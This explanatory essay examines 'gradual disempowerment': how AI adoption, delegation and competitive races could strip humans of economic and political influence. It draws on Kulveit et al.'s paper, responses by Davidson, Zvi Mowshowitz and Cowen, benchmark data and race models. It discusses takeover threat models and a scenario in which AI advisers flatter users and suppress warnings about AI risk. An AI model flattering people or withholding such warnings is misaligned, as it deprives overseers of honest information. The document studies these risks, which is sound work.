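# Could Advanced AI Make Humans Economically Irrelevant or Extinct? How Adoption Decisions Might Lead There, and Whether Governance Can Prevent It

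## Irrelevance, disempowerment and extinction: what is being asked

Human economic irrelevance is a possible future in which AI systems do nearly all productive work and total output hardly depends on what people do. Economists were discussing versions of it by the late 1970s. AI researchers now often link it to the graver possibilities that people would lose their influence over companies, states and culture, and that humanity might die out. Much of the discussion assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the economically valuable work people can do, though some of the effects could begin well before AGI exists.

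The scenarios considered here begin with adoption decisions and don't require an AI system to rebel. An adoption decision is a choice by a firm, state, army or person to use AI for a task or to let it decide something. For example, a company automates its accounts office to save money, a ministry lets software sort benefit claims, an army speeds up its targeting, or a traveller asks an assistant to book flights. Handing over the decision itself is usually called delegation. "Gradual disempowerment" is the loss of human influence through many such separate choices, without AI seizing power. The term comes from an early 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks progress in robotics, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do".

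Researchers use "alignment" to mean how far an AI system, or an institution, does what people want. Work on AI risk has mostly been about whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. But a hospital or a tax office can also be more or less aligned with the people it serves, and it stays aligned partly because it needs them as staff, as taxpayers or as customers who could go elsewhere. An AI system could follow its operator's instructions exactly while the institution around it stopped being accountable to anyone but the operator.

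### Four outcomes that come apart

Public debate tends to conflate falling wages, a falling labour share, loss of influence and extinction. Wages here are what a worker earns, adjusted for prices. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital such as machines, land and software. Loss of influence can be relative or absolute. Under relative disempowerment people live well but have less and less influence over what happens, while under absolute disempowerment they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Extinction means that no people are left.

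Each can occur without the next, as an invented country shows. It has 100 workers and an income of 1,000, of which 600 goes to wages, or 6 per worker. AI then makes the work easy enough for 32 more people to do. Income rises to 1,100 and the wage bill to 660, but 132 workers now share it, so pay falls to 5 each. Wages have fallen, but the labour share is still 60%.

Some years later, automated factories double the country's income to 2,200, and the wage bill rises to 880. Average pay reaches a record of about 6.7, while the labour share falls to 40%. Voters still tax the factories and can shut the ones they dislike, so nobody has lost influence. Suppose the banks, ministries and broadcasters then delegate most of their decisions to AI. Citizens experience relative disempowerment if they live comfortably on a public dividend but can no longer change much. The disempowerment becomes absolute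 if the dividend stops and they have no means of getting it back. Extinction would require something further that kills them all.

Evidence for one outcome is therefore weak evidence for the next. A drop in translators' pay is little help in predicting who will control the state in thirty years, and even a correct forecast of rising wages would not show that people will keep their influence. A low labour share, meaning that workers receive little of a country's income, does not make them economically irrelevant, because irrelevance depends on what would happen to output if they stopped working. A country that paid workers only 5% of its income would still depend on them completely if they ran the power grid. Economists' models of wages under automation deal mainly with the first two outcomes.

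### From capability to harm

The arguments about adoption, both for and against, involve the same chain of events. An AI system becomes able to do some task at an acceptable price, and someone with the authority decides to use it. That person's institution comes to depend less on people. People may then be worse off, because those in charge have less reason to pay, consult or protect them.

CBS News uses an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., to show how AI could make workers economically irrelevant. Its chief executive has known the workers' families for years and would rather keep everyone on. Then a technology firm starts selling robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office, and a competitor buys them. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and do not care who made it, so the chief executive must either dismiss the staff or go out of business. If the same thing happened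 in every trade, hardly anyone would have a job.

The illustration is clear, but it assumes that the machines are better at every part of the job, that customers are indifferent, and that no law or agreement binds all the hammer makers at once. If any of these is false, the chief executive has a choice again. The later steps can fail too. A firm that adopts AI may hire more people because its sales grow, and an institution that needs no human labour may still have to obey voters or shareholders.

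The third step is hard to undo because the company comes to need its workers less while everyone comes to need the machines more. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that when something goes wrong there may be no human able to fix it. A decision to adopt AI that was easy to reverse in its first year might be very hard to reverse in its tenth.

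The people who make these decisions face different degrees of pressure. Executives fear losing customers to rivals with lower costs and prices. Military commanders perhaps have the least choice, because if one side lets AI make decisions in battle, an opponent that waits for human judgement will be slower and could lose. Officials can save money and speed up services by automating them, and they also watch what other states do. Their choices carry a particular risk because states have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight and enforce the law, and automation could make states less dependent on them for all three.

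Consumers face the least pressure to adopt AI, and they make by far the most decisions. They won't go bankrupt if they refuse an AI assistant, but they use one because it saves an hour. They also buy the cheaper hammer, and that leaves the executive little choice about adopting AI. So the pressure on any one decision-maker comes largely from other people's decisions.

### Horses, and the drift into dependence

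A comparison between workers and horses, made by the economist and Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief, still shapes much of this debate. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), an article based on testimony to the US Congress, uses it to show that high and rising productivity doesn't prove that a worker's position is secure. Economists usually measure labour productivity as output divided by the number of workers or the hours they work. If tractors gradually replace horses on a farm and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises until the last horse is gone.

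By 1982 Leontief had widened the claim, arguing that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because earlier machines had displaced human muscle, while the new ones were taking over the functions of the nervous system, in services as well as in factories (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). He saw reasons to think that human labour would not remain the principal factor of production, as it had always been. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) wrote that the role of humans would shrink as that of horses had, "to the point where they were all replaced by tractors".

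According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, horses were still indispensable on farms, in transport and in war as late as 1910, after decades of industrial change, but by 1960 they were obsolete in all three and the American horse population had fallen by 85%. Nothing similar has happened to people so far. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has generally stayed far below that level since, and median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared. His warning has gone unfulfilled for four decades, which counts against it, but the record of horses up to 1910 would have been a badly misleading guide to their prospects.

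The comparison also fails to distinguish the four outcomes. Horses lost their work and then most of their population, because their owners had little other reason to feed and breed so many. Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, and many own property and can vote. The comparison is therefore most relevant to the value of work. Whether it applies beyond that depends on whether people could keep their property and votes once nobody needed their labour.

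Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the question of control to a wide readership with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine Wired. He traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The essay quotes at length a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with home-made bombs. Kurzweil had reproduced the passage in a book. In it, society grows more complicated and machines more intelligent, and people let the machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep everything running are too complex for humans to make, and people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicidal. Humanity reaches this point without deliberately handing over power or losing it in a revolt. The passage also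 considers a case in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and the rest of humanity becomes superfluous because nobody needs its work.

This extract drew attention out of proportion to its place in the essay. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on it, when Joy's main concern was technologies that could copy themselves destructively. Still, the extract describes most of the chain: machines become capable, people hand decisions over to them for good reasons, and nobody can reverse the resulting dependence. It explains much less about why people who saw the danger would fail to hold back. Kaczynski described a drift in which people delegate because it works. Later writers focus on competition, which they argue would force even those who prefer to keep humans in charge to delegate.

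### What AI can do in late 2026

Capability is the step in the chain that researchers have measured most closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November. According to a news report on the update, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a job by giving AI agents real freelance projects. In October 2025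 the best agent did 2.5% of them to a standard a paying client would accept. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*.

The growth rate in METR's trend seems solid, but the exact time horizons are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable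 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Naam applies a larger discount in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, AI completes tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty instructions and tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. How much this matters for adoption depends on how easily users can check the results. Unlike a surgeon, a firm that can spot a bad result at a glance will readily use a system that fails half the time.

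The index has other limits. It consists of 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields from architecture to audio, and human reviewers compare each AI result with the work of the professional who did the original job. The median project took that professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Unlike in programming, the jobs that take people longest here are not reliably the hardest for AI. The projects include no manual work, conversations with clients or assignments that run for months, so a score of 41.3% represents a good deal less than 41.3% of remote work. Welingelichte Kringen adds that the models still struggle when many files have to fit together, as in a building plan. Even so, the score was about 16% in July, and a client choosing between a freelancer and a model in November had a more capable model to consider than in the summer.

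Four positions start from roughly these facts. Kulveit and his colleagues hold that gradual adoption takes away human influence even if every system works as intended, since institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. Others emphasize races, in which each competitor gains by moving faster or more carelessly than the rest, though all would be safer if all held back. They expect competition to push firms and states into adopting AI in ways they can see are dangerous. Advocates of full automation think it is coming whatever anyone decides and will make people much richer. Critics of technological determinism, the doctrine that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it, disagree with all three. They argue that societies can refuse a technology or use it for other purposes.

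## The case that gradual adoption takes away human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument that gave this loss of influence its name. The six researchers reason from incentives and history and report no experiment. A version of the paper, *Position*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), later appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue for AI research. They make six claims:

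1. Large systems such as governments and economies satisfy human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Some of what the systems already reward is bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
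5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The authors would call that last outcome an existential catastrophe, a term for the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, whether or not everyone dies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this but thinks the opening claim is too generous to existing institutions. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that these institutions often serve people badly and that countries get by because they have so much surplus to waste. If so, institutions could get much worse before anyone went hungry, and people might be slow to notice.

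### Votes, purchases and the need for workers

A city bus company illustrates the difference between explicit and implicit control. Passengers have explicit control because they can complain, buy a bicycle or vote against the councillors who run the service. But the company also needs drivers and mechanics, who mostly live in the city themselves. They will refuse to take out a bus with bad brakes, and if they strike, the buses stop the same morning. This control is implicit, and nobody designed it as a safeguard for passengers. If the council buys driverless buses and lets an AI system plan the routes, passengers keep all their formal rights, but the implicit control is gone.

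Formal rights may also lose force if people lose the leverage behind them. A boycott only works if customers have money to withhold. Rulers who want to ignore an election must consider whether the army and police will go along. Zvi thinks the paper neglects this last kind of leverage, ordinary people's ability to rebel or refuse to take part. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and fit to work and fight.

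Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of implicit control is hard to recognise because no society has ever been without it. Its importance is hard to test for the same reason. Slave economies depended completely on people who were treated with great cruelty, so being needed for work is not enough to protect people. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet politicians court them, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But retired people have working relatives, and their governments still rely on human soldiers and officials. Neither case closely resembles a whole population without economic value.

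### The economy

According to figures Kulveit and colleagues use, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the labour share, the part of income paid to workers, is about 60%. Firms therefore need people both as workers and as customers. Most households pay for what they buy with wages, so if they lost their jobs, they could also lose much of their influence as customers.

Firms have obvious reasons to adopt AI. Training one engineer takes years, but a company with one good AI system can run a thousand copies of it day and night if it can pay for the computing power. Once competitors let AI set prices and order stock minute by minute, a manager who insists on approving each decision costs the firm money.

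Some of the damage could come before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when people stop paying for human skills because they expect machines to make them worthless. Suppose that professional training costs a student $100,000 in fees and lost pay, then adds $10,000 a year to earnings, or $300,000 over a thirty-year career, ignoring interest. A student who expects AI to take over the profession after eight years of work counts on only $80,000 in extra earnings and does not enrol. Employers who share that expectation close their trainee schemes. Eight years later, fewer skilled people are left to compete with the AI, so firms have more reason to use it, even if it has turned out worse than everyone expected. The shortage of professionals would raise their pay and draw some students back, but firms that have already rebuilt their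 work around AI may not be hiring.

People could lose relative influence over the economy and still live comfortably. If output grew from 100 to 1,000 while household spending doubled from 70 to 140, households would be twice as rich, but their share of spending would fall from 70% to 14%. The rest would go on data centres, power stations, factories that make machines, and whatever governments buy. A consumer boycott that once threatened most producers would then threaten only a few.

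People's loss of economic power becomes absolute when they can no longer afford what they need. AI businesses also use land and electricity. If their demand tripled the price of housing, food and heating, households with twice the money could buy a third less of them than before.

Both pictures assume that people's share of income shrinks. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risks, doubts this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he accepts that human wages would disappear. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among workers that anyone can copy may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50%. The 70% could then survive even if the 60% collapsed. The paper he is responding to doesn't adequately explain why AI would come to own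 capital, so his objection succeeds on that point. It offers less comfort to people who own no shares, because Davidson expects economic power to end up with a small fraction of humanity.

### Culture

People have always created culture, meaning art, customs and beliefs, and passed it on to each other, which has limited how harmful it can become. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep finding recruits or die out, and a nation whose beliefs ruined its farming would soon be weaker than its neighbours. Davidson rejects much of the paper but thinks it makes a great point in arguing that these limits would no longer apply once AI did the work. A society could then adopt beliefs that were disastrous for its own members and still grow richer and better armed.

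People who make and consume culture have reasons to adopt AI voluntarily. An AI system can write a song or a serial for one listener at almost no cost, and an AI companion is available at any hour and doesn't get bored. People might well enjoy these things and still become relatively disempowered, if AI systems produced most of what shaped their opinions and firms tuned those systems to hold attention. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people could no longer follow or join the discussions that decided how they lived, or that the prevailing ideas had become hostile to human freedom or even human survival.

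Davidson replies that people would still control demand, because as long as they have the money, producers must make what people want. Davidson also argues that people who let AI products exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing. In a comment under the essay, Kulveit objected that this treats preferences as given, when culture largely forms them. Kulveit gave the example of some anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan. Their owners have almost no economic power, yet in Kulveit's view they influence what Elon Musk, the world's richest person, thinks about American politics.

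The example does show that people without money can influence the very rich. But the account holders live on the income from their posts, so they post what an audience already rewards. Another commenter on Davidson's essay drew a more hopeful lesson from the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to it because hardly anyone on its side was as witty. AI could make wit abundant, so if people preferred writing that defended human interests, a small share of the world's AI systems could supply enough of it to compete with the rest.

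### The state

Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they can manage without their citizens' taxes. Political scientists disagree about how large oil's effect is. States also depend on soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks, who may be slow to carry out orders they think are wrong.

Governments may welcome AI because it saves money and time and does not take bribes. They also have more to lose than companies do if they fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI first to advise them on which laws to pass, then to draft those laws, and eventually to explain what the law is. Human decisions might come to seem inefficient or a security risk.

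A relatively disempowered citizen might be quite satisfied with such a state. Permits would arrive the same day, crime would be low and elections would take place on schedule, though the winners would sign laws they could not have written and could not check. The citizen would become absolutely disempowered when the state withdrew something essential, such as an income or the right to travel, and there was no official to persuade and no court whose reasoning a human could follow.

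Zvi doubts that taxes matter as much as the comparison with oil suggests. He recalls the American politician Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax, and notes that they could still vote. He thinks people are really protected by the authorities' need for them to turn up for work. Davidson questions whether delegating to AI is a loss at all. A government of well-aligned AI systems might be more competent and less selfish than one of humans, and insisting on human judgement could be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. He largely accepts the paper's argument that ordinary citizens would lose influence, but disagrees with it about the people at the top, who he thinks would keep their power.

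Some people would accept relative disempowerment in all three systems. In a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution although individual aristocrats did not necessarily live any worse. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that the losers keep their property and safety after they lose the power to defend them, and the French aristocracy lost both in the 1790s.

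### Why one system might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on voters to tax and regulate companies that stopped serving them, or on the press and public opinion to correct governments that went wrong. They argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence each other in ways that either support or undermine human values. Money can fund campaigns for or against worker protections, and a government that can restrain companies for citizens could also side with companies and restrain citizens. Firms that replaced their staff with AI would have a motive to spend part of the savings on winning friendlier laws and public attitudes, which would let them replace more staff and save more.

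The three systems' influence on each other could work in either direction. The paper says all three start out fairly well aligned with people, so each could just as well help keep the others aligned. For people to lose influence, the pressure to adopt AI must act on all three at once and be stronger than anything voters and consumers do to resist it while they still have power. The paper gives good reasons to expect such pressure but does not assess whether it would be stronger than the resistance.

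Even when a correction succeeds, using one system to protect people from another shifts the burden onto the protecting system, which must then stay aligned under greater strain. The paper's main example is redistribution. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every household an income. People can buy what they need, so the economic problem is solved for the moment. But their security used to come from several sources, including an employer, the chance of finding another one, and a state that wanted their taxes, and now it comes only from the state.

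The state's incentives have also changed. When a household earned $60,000 and paid $15,000 of it in tax, a government that drove it out of work or out of the country lost $15,000 a year. Now that the household pays no tax and receives $50,000 a year, the government would save that money by cutting it off, and the AI companies that provide the revenue would probably be glad to pay less. Citizens can still vote, but they now rely on their votes to protect their whole income, in a state that no longer needs them as taxpayers and may soon not need them as soldiers or clerks.

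Davidson suggests a way to reduce this dependence. The state could tax AI to give everyone capital, which they would be legally required to invest, drawing only the returns. People would then have an income that no government had to renew each year. Kulveit answered that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people would still depend on the state. Davidson replied that property already depends on the state today. But people would have more to lose if there were no paid work. Someone who is robbed of their savings today can go on earning, while a pensioner whose pension disappears may have nothing to live on, and without paid work everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Davidson's scheme doesn't make that loss any smaller, but it does make it less likely, because confiscating assets is more conspicuous than trimming an annual payment.

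### Whether obedient AI would be enough

Zvi thinks that even if AI models were completely aligned with their developers and users, humanity would only reach a second phase of the problem. In this scenario, AI systems do what their owners ask, and the owners ask for profit, votes or military advantage. The scenario does not require the systems to be misaligned, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or conspire.

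Davidson disagrees. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in power rather than disempowering everyone. He grants that all humans could lose power even if technical alignment is solved, but guesses, in notes he calls very rough, that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

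Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied that the argument holds if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it fails if an aligned system is one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Most people would accept that the second kind of system would solve the problem, but few companies are likely to ask for one.

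Even when the definitions are clear, Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whose orders the AI would follow. Kulveit expects the systems inside an institution to serve the institution, whoever is in charge. He thinks presidents and chief executives often serve their organisations more than they control them. In his view, an AI that worked for the US government in general would leave the government's human leaders rubber-stamping decisions. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and both the state and the citizens would fight that. Davidson asks why office-holders would let themselves be sidelined when they could see it coming and change the AI's goals. Davidson also argues that a system that really served the state should pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

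Kulveit uses the British monarchy as evidence that formal power can become hollow. Tax officials still collect revenue in the name of His Majesty, whose predecessors once decided how to spend it. A commenter objected that the monarchy didn't lose its power through quiet drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Louis XVI. The history supports Kulveit's narrow point that titles can outlast power, but it is poor evidence that power can be transferred painlessly and without resistance. The people who gained the power were also other humans, with armies of their own.

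The economist Tyler Cowen raised a broader objection, asking when humans were ever in control. With or without AI, any individual would be almost helpless if the rest of society combined against them, yet that hardly ever happens. Cowen sees no reason why AI systems in rival countries should combine against people, and he expects them to check and balance each other indefinitely. Zvi replies that the argument doesn't depend on AI systems colluding. He agrees that nobody was in control before, but says that every organisation needed human cooperation, so the overall result suited people reasonably well. He argues that competition among AI systems would not restore that need, just as competition and checks and balances among people have not given monkeys what they want.

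Zvi makes a good case that Cowen answered a different argument. But his reply assumes that owners would increasingly let AI systems act on their own, because anyone who controlled them closely would lose to someone who didn't. He admits that this premise is not explicit in the paper, and whether it holds depends on how strong competition is. Without it, a shareholder could tell an obedient system to make as much money as possible and hand it over, and would lose nothing by staying out of the daily decisions.

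The argument holds even if AI never rebels, though in a weaker form than originally presented. There is a strong case that most people could lose influence to institutions and to the few who own or run them. Those few would lose control as well only if AI served them imperfectly or if competition were so fierce that they had to put staying competitive ahead of what they want. Whether they keep control may matter little to people who don't own or run an institution.

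### Advisers who could sound the alarm

An obvious objection is that people with aligned AI could ask it where present trends were leading, and a truthful system would tell them that they were about to lose control and suggest what to do. Davidson asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies could be disempowered under such conditions. They would want to know, and they would have strong selfish reasons to act. They would be few enough to negotiate, and because they would deal with each other repeatedly, each could punish the others for cheating.

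The objection is especially strong against a gradual process, because people would have years to study it, with AI to help them, while a sudden takeover would leave no time to learn. Davidson adds that moderate misalignment may not last. Millions of AI researchers working at more than a hundred times human speed would either be aligned well enough to keep improving their successors' alignment, or be so badly misaligned that the danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power.

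Davidson tries to build the best case against his own view, and it depends on the possibility that truthful advisers won't be available. He imagines about twenty leading AI developers and hundreds of firms that adapt their models for customers. The customers like systems that flatter them and their political side, and they stop using the ones that don't. A system that warned about the effects of AI would embarrass the company selling it. Eventually the companies convince themselves that their products are honest, and even their own executives have nobody to tell them otherwise. A minority still pays for truthful advice, but others take its warnings as an attack.

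Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still judged it a small risk. Customers can check much of an AI system's output, and a model that has to be truthful about engineering and finance may be truthful about politics too. Employees would want honest systems for their own use, and a company could keep one for internal use even if it sold a more soothing one. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they are weaker for long-range political forecasts, which nobody can check in time.

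Good advice would not guarantee agreement either. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades and still argue about who should bear the cost of dealing with it. A treaty to limit delegation to AI would raise a similar question, because the leading country or company would give up the most. In Davidson's version, one side's AI would need to inspect the other's training data and code to be sure that it would keep a promise, but the other side would refuse for fear of espionage. Voters and leaders also have conflicting wishes. A person may want both to keep control in thirty years and to win the next election, and an obedient adviser can help with the second at the expense of the first.

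Zvi thinks disempowerment is the most likely result of solving alignment, but he accepts that asking an aligned and more intelligent AI how to prevent it could work. He would not want this as the main plan, because some steps can't be reversed. For example, companies might release powerful systems to everyone before anyone asks an AI this question. There may also be less time than "gradual" implies. Zvi cites a summary by the writer Benjamin Todd in which the process takes perhaps five to ten years, and Zvi thinks the point of no return could come sooner. To act on a clear warning in the third year, a government would have to give up systems that its revenue, and possibly its defence, already depended on.

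## The case that competition forces dangerous adoption

Drift can explain how people might lose control without noticing. Writers who emphasise competition think that even a company or government that saw the danger would find it hard to stop. They draw on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the best choice depends on what others choose. In some games, all the players end up worse off even though each acts sensibly.

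### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two insurers, Northern and Southern, are each deciding whether to let AI settle claims without a human check. If neither does, each makes a profit of 3. If only one does, it saves money, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other, so it makes 4 and the other makes 1. If both do, both cut prices, neither gains customers, and both pay for mistakes that nobody catches, so each makes 2. Each cell of the table lists Northern's profit first.

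| | Southern holds back | Southern adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Northern holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Northern adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Southern does, Northern makes more by adopting. If Southern holds back, adopting brings Northern 4 instead of 3, and if Southern adopts, 2 instead of 1. Southern faces the same choice, so both adopt and each makes 2, although each would have made 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in 2026, applied it to AI companies and warned that even an industry-wide agreement might not be enough, since China could surge ahead if the US held back.

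A penalty can make holding back the better choice. If a regulator fines any insurer 1.5 for adopting, a firm makes 2.5 if it adopts alone and 0.5 if both adopt. Each firm now does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both make 3 and neither pays the fine. Any penalty above 1 works, because a firm gains 1 by adopting. But the penalty must apply to both firms. If it applied only to Northern, Northern would hold back, Southern would adopt, and Northern would make 1, less than it made with no rule. A firm can therefore consistently oppose a rule that applies only to itself and support the same rule for everyone.

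Without the penalty, the game changes if adopting alone brings only 2.5, perhaps because customers avoid an insurer without human staff when they can find one that has them. If Southern holds back, Northern prefers to hold back too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If Southern adopts, Northern still prefers 2 to 1. Both firms holding back and both adopting are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how much the firms trust each other. If Northern thinks Southern will hold back with probability q, it expects 1 + 2q from holding back and 2 + 0.5q from adopting, so it holds back only if q is above two-thirds. A promise is useful here because a firm that expects the other to keep its word has no reason to break its own. Even a fine of 0.25 on adopting, far too small to matter in the original game, would lower the confidence required from two-thirds to a half.

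Real firms make such choices repeatedly, which makes restraint easier to sustain even in the original game. Suppose each insurer holds back until the other adopts, then adopts permanently. An insurer that adopts first gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so it gains nothing overall if it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. This strategy requires each insurer to notice quickly when the other adopts, and it fails if a one-year lead is enough to drive the other out of business.

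The game includes only the insurers' profits. Customers usually benefit when firms undercut each other, and an agreement between insurers not to compete may well be illegal. To show that competition over AI is dangerous, one must also show that adoption harms people outside the game or risks a disaster for everyone.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single-round race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a number µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

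A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, at s = µ/(en).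 The probability of disaster is therefore

risk = 1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With two teams, full enmity and µ equal to 1, the risk is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. A team that knows only its own takes more risks the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. Setting µ to 1 in their formulas gives these risks:

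| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the earlier model, reducing enmity between teams always reduces risk. Adding teams usually increases it, although when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make it more likely that a strong and careful one wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) supports the usual pattern with a newer model, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

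Ignorance is, surprisingly, safest in every row, but this result assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their model, a team that is ahead by half a point wins 62% of the time if luck matters a lot, and more than 99% of the time if it matters very little. They found that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads nearly always decide the race. Rivals who learn that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, while those who learn that they are close cut more. Luck weakens the temptation for close rivals because a slight lead no longer guarantees victory.

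Ignorance made the race to build the first atomic bomb worse. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations and tests. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

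### When the racers fear the disaster

Each team chooses only once in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and widening the gap never reduces the risk. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

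Whether the firms hold back depends on the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time spent racing. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint can't hold. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing can't hold, because a firm with a lead gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. Between these limits, lasting restraint and permanent racing are both stable, as in the insurers' game when adopting alone brings 2.5. In one of the paper's examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. In that case, a leader who slows down hoping its rival will follow ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, if the rival doesn't follow. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

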